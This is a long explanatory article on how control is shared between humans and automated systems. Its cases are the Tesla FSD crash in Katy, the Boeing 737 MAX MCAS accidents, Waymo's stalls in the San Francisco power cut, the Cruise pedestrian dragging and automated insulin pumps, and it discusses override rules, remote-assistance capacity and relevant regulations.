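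The driver in Tongling had too little time to overrule the car, whereas the car in Katy obeyed its driver at once. If the data are right, the Katy driver's command accelerated the car to the speed at which it hit the house. Drivers need an override in case the automation fails, but it works as intended only if they mean to use it and understand what will happen next.

### What the records leave open

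The street ends at a junction where traffic has to turn right, and security footage shows the car going straight. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still light. As of early October 2026, the NTSB does not appear to have published a finding on the probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is investigating the crash separately.

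The driver, a 44-year-old man delivering food, told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. According to the criminal complaint, described in Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*, he pressed the accelerator harder and harder, then held it to the floor for about six seconds, and never touched the brake in the last minute before the crash. Investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or floor mat in the way. Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid".

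The complaint concludes that he acted recklessly, but no court has decided that yet. The medical evidence is weaker than the pedal data because a brief faint can leave no signs for a hospital to find. The searches suggest a motive for making FSD go faster, but they are little evidence of a motive for driving into a house.

Tesla gave the same account of the pedal as the NTSB. Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* reports that Tesla's vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote within days that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way and reached 73 mph. Tesla and the NTSB both relied on data recorded by the car, so their agreement is less reassuring than it may seem. The victim's family has sued Tesla and the driver. Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026) reports the family's allegation that the car either failed to recognise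 the end of the street or accelerated without a command.

It is also unclear whether the driver or FSD was steering. According to the investigator who wrote the complaint, pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed but leaves the steering to FSD. Shortly before the crash, FSD had signalled left and begun to turn towards the next delivery. As the driver pressed harder, the steering wheel straightened and the car carried on towards the houses. Either he also turned the wheel, or FSD abandoned the turn, perhaps because the car was going too fast to make it. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concludes that the NTSB's finding clears FSD in this crash. That conclusion is premature because nobody has yet publicly explained why the wheel straightened.

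### What a pressed pedal can mean

A driver may press the accelerator deliberately, by mistake or involuntarily. The pedal sensor gives the same reading in each case, so a car would need to measure other things as well to tell them apart.

| Input | What the driver wants | Signs the car might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | More speed | Eyes on the road, steering corrections, pressure that varies with traffic |
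| Mistaken | Usually to brake | A sudden hard press, often with an obstacle close ahead |
| Involuntary | Nothing | Closed eyes or a slumped head, no steering corrections, pressure unrelated to the road |

None of these signs is conclusive. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may be alert and looking straight at the obstacle, so an eye-tracking camera would not catch the error. A camera in the footwell could show which pedal the foot is on, but not which one the driver meant to press. A sudden hard press may be a deliberate attempt to get out of another car's way.

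The Katy data do not fit neatly into one row of the table. The gradual build-up of pressure on the accelerator looks more deliberate than mistaken, but it is strange for a driver who can see houses ahead to head towards them at full throttle for six seconds without braking. A leg that stiffened during a loss of consciousness could hold the pedal down, though that would not easily explain the gradual build-up.

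A driver can press the accelerator deliberately without understanding how that affects the automation. Someone who presses it to hurry the car along may expect the automation to keep making turns and stopping for obstacles, and so take over more of the driving than they realise. The complaint alleges that the Katy driver had used the accelerator to carry the car through a junction with a stop sign moments earlier. If the car lets a driver do this without consequence, he may learn to treat the accelerator as a way of adjusting FSD, without realising that pressing it also removes one of FSD's protections.

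### Ways to settle a conflict

The simplest rule is that the human's command always wins. This rule is easy to remember, lets the driver override the automation when it is wrong, and meets the definition of local interruption because the software cannot block the driver's command. But it gives every input in the table the same authority.

If the car's command always overrides the driver's, a mistaken or unconscious driver can do less damage, but a faulty sensor can trap a competent driver. A driver caught on a level crossing as the barriers come down should drive through the barrier, but a car that refuses to accelerate towards an obstacle would hold them on the tracks.

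Designers can instead limit what either side may command. The car could obey the accelerator only up to a certain speed above the speed limit, or until it predicts a collision. The automation could have so little steering force that any adult can overpower it. With limits on the accelerator, the car does not need to work out why the pedal is down, because full throttle towards a house is dangerous whether the driver is reckless, confused or unconscious. The car does still need to detect the house correctly.

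The last option is a short delay in which the car holds back and asks the driver to confirm. A rough calculation suggests that Katy left enough time for this. The published accounts do not give the car's speed when the pedal reached the floor. If it was 30 mph, and the car then accelerated evenly to 73 mph over six seconds, it covered about 138 metres. With braking at 8 m/s², the figure used for the Tongling crash, the results are:

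| Car cuts power and brakes | Speed at that moment | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 seconds at full throttle | 71 km/h | 105 m | 25 m |
| After 4 seconds | 94 km/h | 59 m | 43 m |
| After 5 seconds | 106 km/h | 31 m | 54 m |

If it had recognised the end of the street, the car could therefore have waited up to four seconds for confirmation and still stopped short of the house.

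If the car asks the driver to confirm by releasing the accelerator and pressing it again, a driver who mistakes it for the brake may well do that. A separate action, such as pressing a button on the steering wheel, would be harder to perform by mistake, and an unconscious driver could not perform it at all. But it takes time, and in the level crossing case the driver may have little to spare and may never have used the button. It makes sense for the car to ask only when it predicts a collision, so that ordinary overtaking stays as quick as before.

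Removing the pedals would prevent pedal errors, but drivers could then no longer use them to override the car. Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached pedals or steering wheel, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### A rule that limits the driver

One international rule already lets a car override its driver's command. United Nations (2024) Regulation No. 175 covers acceleration control for pedal error, which limits a car's acceleration when the driver presses the accelerator hard near an obstacle. It took effect on 23 June 2025, and 59 parties are listed as applying it. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* explains that the systems use sensors to detect objects in front of and behind the car. In Japan, older drivers are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal.

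Japan's transport ministry, which plans to require the function in new automatic cars, has summarised the basic test:

1. The car stands still with an obstacle 1.0 or 1.5 metres away, in front or behind.
2. The tester presses the accelerator all the way down.
3. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle. It also passes if it hits the obstacle at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent more slowly than it would without the function.

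A car that accelerates at 4 m/s² from a standstill reaches about 10 km/h after 1 metre and 12 km/h after 1.5, so the rule permits only a minor bump. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has published a similar test method, in which a standing car accelerates in a straight line towards another car. A draft second part adds a pedestrian and a car moving at creeping speed.

These conditions suit car parks and driveways, where a driver can easily confuse the pedals. They also limit the harm from a mistaken refusal, because a car that doesn't move off usually stays safely where it is. The basic test has little relevance to the Katy crash, in which the car was already moving and the house was far more than 1.5 metres away when the driver began to accelerate.

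Amendments that took effect on 11 January 2026 extended the regulation to light goods vehicles and added further scenarios, according to *Entry into force* (2026), a notice from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. As of May 2026, no vehicle had been certified under the regulation, according to a GlobalAutoRegs report on a meeting of the group drafting a related global rule. The group was still studying how far away an obstacle should trigger the function, how fast drivers press the pedal, and how systems should respond to walls.

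The research on pedal speed could help separate mistaken inputs from deliberate ones, but it is at an early stage. A Korean testing institute is collecting data on how older drivers normally use the pedals and comparing nine real crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The crash recorders took ten readings a second, so a stamp on the pedal that lasts a fifth of a second appears in only two or three readings. In all nine cases, the manufacturer had concluded that the vehicle had no defect. If that conclusion was wrong in any case, the sample of driver errors includes a crash caused by the vehicle.

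### When software kept overruling the pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show the danger of giving the machine too much authority. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights, one faulty sensor reading was enough to activate it.

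The pilots could interrupt MCAS with electric switches on the control wheel, which also moved the tail back. But MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches if the false reading continued. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped a runaway tail on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections and lost control.

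To stop MCAS permanently, pilots had to switch off electric power to the tail and turn a wheel by hand. The Ethiopian crew switched off the power, but they were flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the wheel far enough. The power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

In its 2019 safety recommendation report on the accidents, the NTSB said that Boeing, when assessing this hazard, had assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it immediately, with the normal controls and without exceptional skill or strength. A US House committee that investigated the aircraft in 2020 found that Boeing's documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, and that the company's own testing had shown that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

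According to the NTSB, Boeing checked its assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could set MCAS off. The test pilots therefore had one problem to solve, while the crews of the two flights also had a control column shaking to warn of a stall and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of these mattered while the software kept moving the tail. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider all the alerts a failure could produce, and how pilots respond to them together.

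The pilots formally had priority throughout, since they could always switch MCAS off, but they had to override it again every few seconds until they found the switch that disabled it permanently. A rule about whose command wins is incomplete unless it also covers how long that command holds. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once for each event, and never push harder than a pilot could counter by pulling on the column. These changes limit the software much as Regulation 175 limits the driver, but more strictly, because an aircraft in flight cannot stay still.

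### Drivers without a reason to step in

Giving the human priority does little good if the human does not know anything is wrong. NHTSA has been investigating this problem in FSD since October 2024. It opened the current stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage.

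FSD relies entirely on cameras, which sun glare, fog and airborne dust can blind. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that was supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also found that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

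Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The count of nine may be too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents. Nine crashes among millions of cars do not give a crash rate, but the investigation is about whether the warning works when drivers need it.

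In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several break the warning into the same steps as the time condition. Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching off. It must also provide any research on how quickly drivers react. NHTSA could use these figures to check whether a driver had time to respond, not only whether an alert appeared.

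In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on safety. Making an alert milder can be reasonable, because drivers learn to ignore one that sounds too often. But drivers see a silent message only if they are looking at the screen, and in fog a careful driver should be looking at the road.

NHTSA also asks about updates meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. An engineering analysis can end with a recall or with the investigation being closed, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, but neither appears to have happened by early October.

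The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. It therefore asks Tesla to account for its advertising as well as its software. One example it lists is a Tesla post claiming that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed that would have had little reason to take over in fog.

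## The San Francisco power cut of 2025 and driverless cars that ask remote staff

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars there. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many also stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes while their requests to the company's remote staff piled up.

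Waymo's cars are Level 4, so nobody inside has to be ready to drive. The human overseers work in offices, some on another continent, and respond to requests that the cars send when their software can't confidently determine how to proceed. This removes the risk of an overseer fainting at the wheel or pressing the wrong pedal, but a few dozen overseers serve thousands of cars, so a car may have to wait for help.

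### What the stalled cars blocked

That evening Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described groups of up to five Waymo cars stalled at street corners in the rain. Waymo suspended its service shortly after 7 p.m. and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

City supervisors questioned Waymo about the outage on 2 March 2026. According to a summary of the hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve stalled cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled cars also obstructed fire crews called to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in one case they spent 53 minutes on hold.

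Waymo told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three cases fit that description, but one involved a 40-minute wait for an ambulance.

The number of stalled cars is less clear. SFCTA gives more than 1,500, but the fleet had only about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA's figure therefore probably counts stops rather than cars, and some cars stopped more than once. Dividing that figure by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because some cars may have stopped behind other stalled cars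 rather than at a signal.

### Advice and remote driving

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Occasionally it also sends a confirmation check, a request for a remote worker to confirm the safest choice before the car goes on. The car normally proceeds after the worker answers. The software does all the steering and braking.

In remote assistance, a driverless car asks remote staff for advice but drives itself. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes over a network. When the connection is slow, a car waiting for advice can stand still until the advice comes, while a remotely driven car keeps moving on commands based on an old picture.

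In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way network delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that answered. Waymo's figures were 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla said its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. When staff are advising a stationary car, that delay hardly matters compared with the minutes a request can wait to be read.

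Waymo's ordinary remote staff only give advice. A US-based team that deals with crashes and other incidents can also move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Waymo (2026) said that about 70 remote staff, including that team, are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

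The companies also assured him that their software would ignore dangerous advice. A Waymo car may reject a suggestion from its remote staff, whereas the car in Katy had obeyed its driver at once. But an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The software requests help when it is uncertain, so it may have difficulty recognising a wrong answer.

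### Why the requests piled up

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, attributes the delays to a spike in the confirmation checks that its cars send to remote staff. The company had introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time they created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the existing congestion.

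Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, since the power cut also affected cellular networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considers that explanation and two others, and labels all three speculation. The cars might have rejected everything the remote staff suggested, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo's later account supports this last explanation most directly, but the company has not published the response times that would show how much each one contributed.

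Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two partly overlap, because software decides when a car needs confirmation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, thought the company should have foreseen the problem, given how often California loses power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

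Waymo responded by sending its cars an update with information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At the March hearing it reported further adjustments to the driving software, more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published the worldwide numbers two weeks earlier.

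The update reduces the number of questions, which is probably more effective than hiring people to answer them. It also removes a human check in the very conditions Waymo introduced that check to handle. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff corrected the cars at dark signals. If they nearly always confirmed the car's plan, the checks mostly caused delay.

### How a queue forms

Suppose a company has 15 remote staff who can each answer two requests a minute, or 30 in total, and its cars send 20 requests a minute on a normal evening. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 30 requests every minute.

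| Minutes after the rise | Requests received | Requests answered | Cars waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 10 minutes |

The wait in the last column is the number of cars waiting divided by 30, the number of answers per minute. With these rates, 300 is an upper bound, because a waiting car does not reach any more dark signals and demand falls below 60 as more cars stop.

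The queue would also last longer than the surge in requests that caused it. If demand fell back to 20 requests a minute after ten minutes, the staff could clear only ten more requests a minute than they received, so they would need another half-hour to catch up. A hotline that relied on the same staff would be busy throughout.

On an ordinary day, 15 people look like plenty. If cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests per minute follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of unrelated events. With a mean of 20, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5. More than 30 requests arrive in only about one minute in 75, and the staff soon catch up. Sixty requests in one minute would be nearly nine standard deviations above the mean, which practically never happens by chance.

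A power cut makes this calculation useless because the requests are no longer independent. Hundreds of cars meet the same problem at the same time, so low demand in one part of the city no longer offsets high demand in another. The average becomes even more misleading as the fleet grows. With ten times as many cars and staff, normal demand is 200 requests a minute with a standard deviation of about 14, so the capacity of 300 is seven standard deviations above the mean. A power cut that triples demand would still send the company twice as many requests as it could answer, but it might conclude from those figures that it could manage with fewer staff per car.

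Doubling the staff to 30 would solve the problem in the example, but they would be busy only a third of the time on normal evenings. Reducing requests by more than half would also work. A company could also call in reserves, provided they could start within minutes and the same emergency had not cut them off.

### When stopping is unsafe

A driverless car can stop and wait for help, usually without immediate danger to its passenger. But the wait may hold up people elsewhere who have no time to spare, like the patient whose ambulance was stuck for 40 minutes.

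Engineers call an automated car's safe state its minimal risk condition, and Smith has argued for four years that the SAE levels' definition of this term needs a minimum standard. He thinks a system belongs in Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help. He would arguably put it in Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. The distinction matters because a car that must wait for a remote worker before it can clear the road still depends on a person to finish the driving task.

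Moving out of traffic can be more dangerous than staying stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), seriously injuring her.

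Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering company Exponent, and published both in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over would have been a sensible response to a minor one. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

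Remote staff had no realistic chance of preventing the dragging. If the car's speed rose and fell evenly, it covered the 6 metres in about three and a half seconds. In that time someone would have had to receive the video, understand that a person was under the car and send a command to stay put. According to Quinn Emanuel, the first clip to reach the remote staff ended when the car appeared to stop, before the dragging. More staff or a faster network would not have solved the problem, because the car failed to recognise the danger and began to move without waiting for an answer.

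Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change their software so that they would stay stopped after certain collisions. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later ceased operations.

Pulling out of traffic was the right fallback for Waymo's stalled cars but the wrong one for the Cruise car, which should have stayed still. A single instruction to stop or to pull over can't cover both cases, so a car has to check what is around and beneath it before it moves. If it can't determine whether someone is underneath, it should wait for a person to look, even if it blocks the road.

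### What people in or near the car can do

A passenger in a Waymo car can call the company's support staff or press a button, on the screen or in the app, that sends the driving software a request to pull over. The software then looks for a suitable place to stop. The button is useful for a passenger who feels ill, but it doesn't meet the definition of local interruption because it depends on the software that may be at fault. It would also have done little for passengers in the stalled cars, which had already stopped in the wrong place.

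A real emergency stop for passengers would also have drawbacks. Someone could press it on a motorway, and a frightened passenger may have less information about the traffic than the car has. A better control would stop the car promptly at low speed and bring it to a controlled halt at higher speeds, through a circuit that the driving software can't block.

People outside a driverless car usually have no control they can use to stop it. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The trick is a crude form of local interruption, and it shows why companies hesitate to fit an external stop button, which any passer-by could use to strand a passenger. Trying to stop the car from outside would not have helped in the Cruise collision, because a bystander had only a few seconds to reach it.

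Emergency responders need a way to move a car as well as stop it. Waymo's current cars have a steering wheel and pedals, so a firefighter can drive one away once it is out of automated mode. During the power cut, San Francisco's first responders removed at least two cars themselves. City officials said this was not the responders' job, and Waymo acknowledged that companies rely on them too much.

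A California law, AB 1777, addresses some of the communication problems. From July 2026 it requires companies to run a dedicated line for emergency responders and to put a two-way voice link in each driverless car. Officials can also send a company a message marking off an emergency area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The message could divert moving cars from a fire, but a car that is waiting for remote confirmation may be unable to carry out the instruction.

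Responders can't simply drive a Tesla Cybercab away, because it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. If its software can't move it, they need a remote driver, a tow truck or controls that someone brings and connects. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and certified them as meeting all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining the technical data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on a judgment that certain standards did not apply to this kind of car. The query is not a finding that Tesla broke a rule.

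### Crash rates and what they leave out

Published comparisons suggest that driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers, which is the best argument against making them wait for remote staff more often. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

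The figures for human drivers came from police crash records and mileage in the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo drives most. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 85 per cent fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell the most, by 96 per cent (confidence interval 87 to 99).

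*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) used insurance claims instead, which depend on who is liable. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo also did better than human drivers of recent car models, so its advantage is not simply because its cars are newer than average.

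Waymo employees wrote the first study and co-wrote the second with staff of the insurer Swiss Re. The data sources are partly independent of the company, and errors in the adjustments would have to be very large to reverse results of this size. Neither study covers enough miles to compare death rates. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles at the average human rate. The results apply only to Waymo's cars on the roads it had chosen by then, mostly city streets.

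The studies also can't show how the software would perform alone, because the cars had help from remote staff the whole time. They count crashes, so they miss delays such as a car blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes. Millions of ordinary miles give a good estimate of everyday risk but, like average demand in the queue, are little guide to a day when hundreds of cars have the same problem.

A rule requiring a human driver in every car could therefore cause more injuries than it prevented. But the crash figures don't justify leaving remote assistance without an emergency plan.

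### China's standard for remote assistance

China has made remote assistance part of a mandatory national standard. GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024. According to Sina Auto's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026), the new standard sets specific Level 4 requirements for driving, remote assistance, and how the system communicates with people.

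The division of responsibility limits the role of remote staff. Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, explains in an interview with Tang (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 4 system must do the driving itself within its set conditions and, when necessary, carry out its fallback without relying on a driver in the car. The aim is to stop the car in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. A car that waits in the middle of a junction for an answer from remote staff would fall short of that aim, even if the answer eventually came.

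The standard also requires manufacturers to show, before they can sell a car, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three checks: a review of the company's safety management, an audit of its safety documents, and independent tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. Tang, Sina Auto and SESEC don't mention a maximum response time for remote staff or a minimum number of staff per car.

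Some Chinese cities set minimum ratios of remote staff to cars for trials. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its compiler drafted with language models and describes as not authoritative, lists several. Jiangmen requires at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. Under Shanghai's measures, effective from 30 October 2026, operators must start with one officer per car and may move to one per three with approval. They have 15 minutes to send someone to an immobilised driverless car. These officers supervise test and demonstration cars, which differs from answering occasional questions from a commercial fleet. Still, at one officer for every three cars, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

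The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on training and assessing remote staff. According to AVSC (2026), the guidance also covers the design of their screens and their well-being. Better training should lead to fewer wrong answers like the one in the school bus case, but it does little to shorten the queue when many cars need help at once. A regulator could test for this by simulating a citywide power cut, measuring how long the last car waits for help and recording where it stands while it waits.

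## Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose

An automated insulin delivery system measures its user's glucose every few minutes and changes the insulin dose without waiting for approval. Most users have type 1 diabetes, so their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin over several hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin lowers glucose too far, which can cause seizures or unconsciousness.

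The user of an insulin pump can stop a dose only while the pump is still delivering it, which may take about a minute, even though insulin under the skin takes hours to have its full effect. The user is also asleep for roughly a third of every day.

### The loop and its user

The system repeats the first three of these steps day and night:

1. A sensor with a thin filament under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, typically every one to five minutes. This measurement runs several minutes behind the blood when glucose is changing fast.
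2. A control algorithm, in the pump or on a phone, predicts where glucose is heading, compares the prediction with a target and calculates a dose.
3. The pump pushes rapid-acting insulin through a small tube under the skin. It gives a steady background supply and adds larger doses to correct high glucose.
4. The user announces meals, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate, and answers alarms.

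Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop because the user still has to help control the dose. At meals the user is in the loop, which means the system relies on their input. For the rest of the day they are on the loop, supervising while the pump adjusts the dose itself. During sleep they are out of the loop unless an alarm wakes them.

Low glucose makes it harder for wearers to oversee the pump. Thinking usually begins to suffer when glucose falls to around 54 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), below the normal target range of 70 to 180. Sleep weakens the body's hormonal response to low glucose, and people who have had many lows may lose the shaking and sweating that used to warn them.

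Commercial systems differ in how much they learn about their users. Tandem's Control-IQ, as introduced in 2020, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and raises, lowers or stops insulin at fixed thresholds. It uses settings that the user and clinic enter, such as how far one unit lowers glucose. Omnipod 5 and Medtronic's MiniMed 780G update some of their own settings from the insulin the user has recently needed. The iLet from Beta Bionics goes further, starting from the user's body weight and then working out its own doses. The user describes a meal only as usual, larger or smaller.

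This kind of learning mostly adjusts a few numbers inside equations that engineers wrote. Researchers have also tried neural networks. Kovatchev and colleagues (2024), in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, trained one to imitate an existing controller and tested both on 15 adults for 20 hours each. Glucose stayed in the target range 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the original. The network only copied a controller that already worked, so the result doesn't show that a network could safely learn dosing from patients on its own.

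Adaptation can spare users from entering settings that are wrong or out of date. It also makes the system harder to supervise, because the same reading may lead to a different dose in March than in January. A user of a fixed-rule system can at least repeat the basic calculation.

### A dose that nobody can take back

The simplest correction dose is

dose = (sensor reading − target) / correction factor

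where the correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and one unit lowers glucose by 50. The true value is 130, but a faulty sensor reads 200. The pump should give (130 − 110) / 50 = 0.4 units and instead gives (200 − 110) / 50 = 1.8. The larger dose lowers glucose by 90, so it heads for 40, low enough to be dangerous.

The table shows how this might develop, assuming that the user doesn't eat, that the background insulin would otherwise hold glucose steady, and that the sensor keeps reading 70 too high. It uses a common model of rapid-acting insulin, in which the effect peaks after 75 minutes and ends after six hours. In a real body, the liver would probably release some glucose as the level fell.

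| Time after the dose | Share of the dose that has acted | True glucose | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 130 | 200 |
| 30 minutes | 7% | 124 | 194 |
| 1 hour | 22% | 110 | 180 |
| 2 hours | 55% | 80 | 150 |
| 3 hours | 79% | 59 | 129 |
| 4 hours | 93% | 47 | 117 |
| 6 hours | 100% | 40 | 110 |

Glucose falls below 70 only after about two hours and 25 minutes, and stopping the pump then would not remove the insulin already under the skin. At 1.5 units a minute, a common delivery speed, the pump delivers the whole dose in 72 seconds, and a user would have to cancel within 16 seconds to keep it to the correct 0.4 units. For the time condition, the time budget for preventing the overdose with a stop button is therefore 16 seconds, even though the time to harm is more than two hours.

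Later action can still reduce the harm. The pump can withhold background insulin, but if that normally runs at 0.8 units an hour, it takes an hour and three-quarters to offset the 1.4 units given in error. Withholding insulin also raises glucose slowly, because the insulin would have acted slowly. Sugar works much faster, as long as the user is awake, knows there is a problem and can swallow. If the user can't take sugar, another person has to give glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose, or call for help.

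The error in the last column is worse, because the sensor reads 110, exactly on target, when true glucose reaches 40. That reading would not trigger the software to suspend insulin or sound an alarm, and it will reassure a user who checks the screen.

### Protections against a wrong dose

Real systems rarely give the whole calculated correction at once. When Control-IQ predicts a value above 180, it gives 60 per cent of the correction, at most once an hour. In the example, this would be 1.08 units, and glucose would fall toward 76 instead of 40. If the sensor kept reading high, the system could give more insulin, so spreading out the dose allows more time to discover the error but does not correct it.

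The algorithm also has to subtract insulin that has not acted yet. After half an hour in the example, the sensor still reads 194, and the simple formula would give another 1.7 units. About 1.7 units of the first dose have yet to act, so the correct addition is practically zero. Without this subtraction, the algorithm would give one correction after another before the first had time to work.

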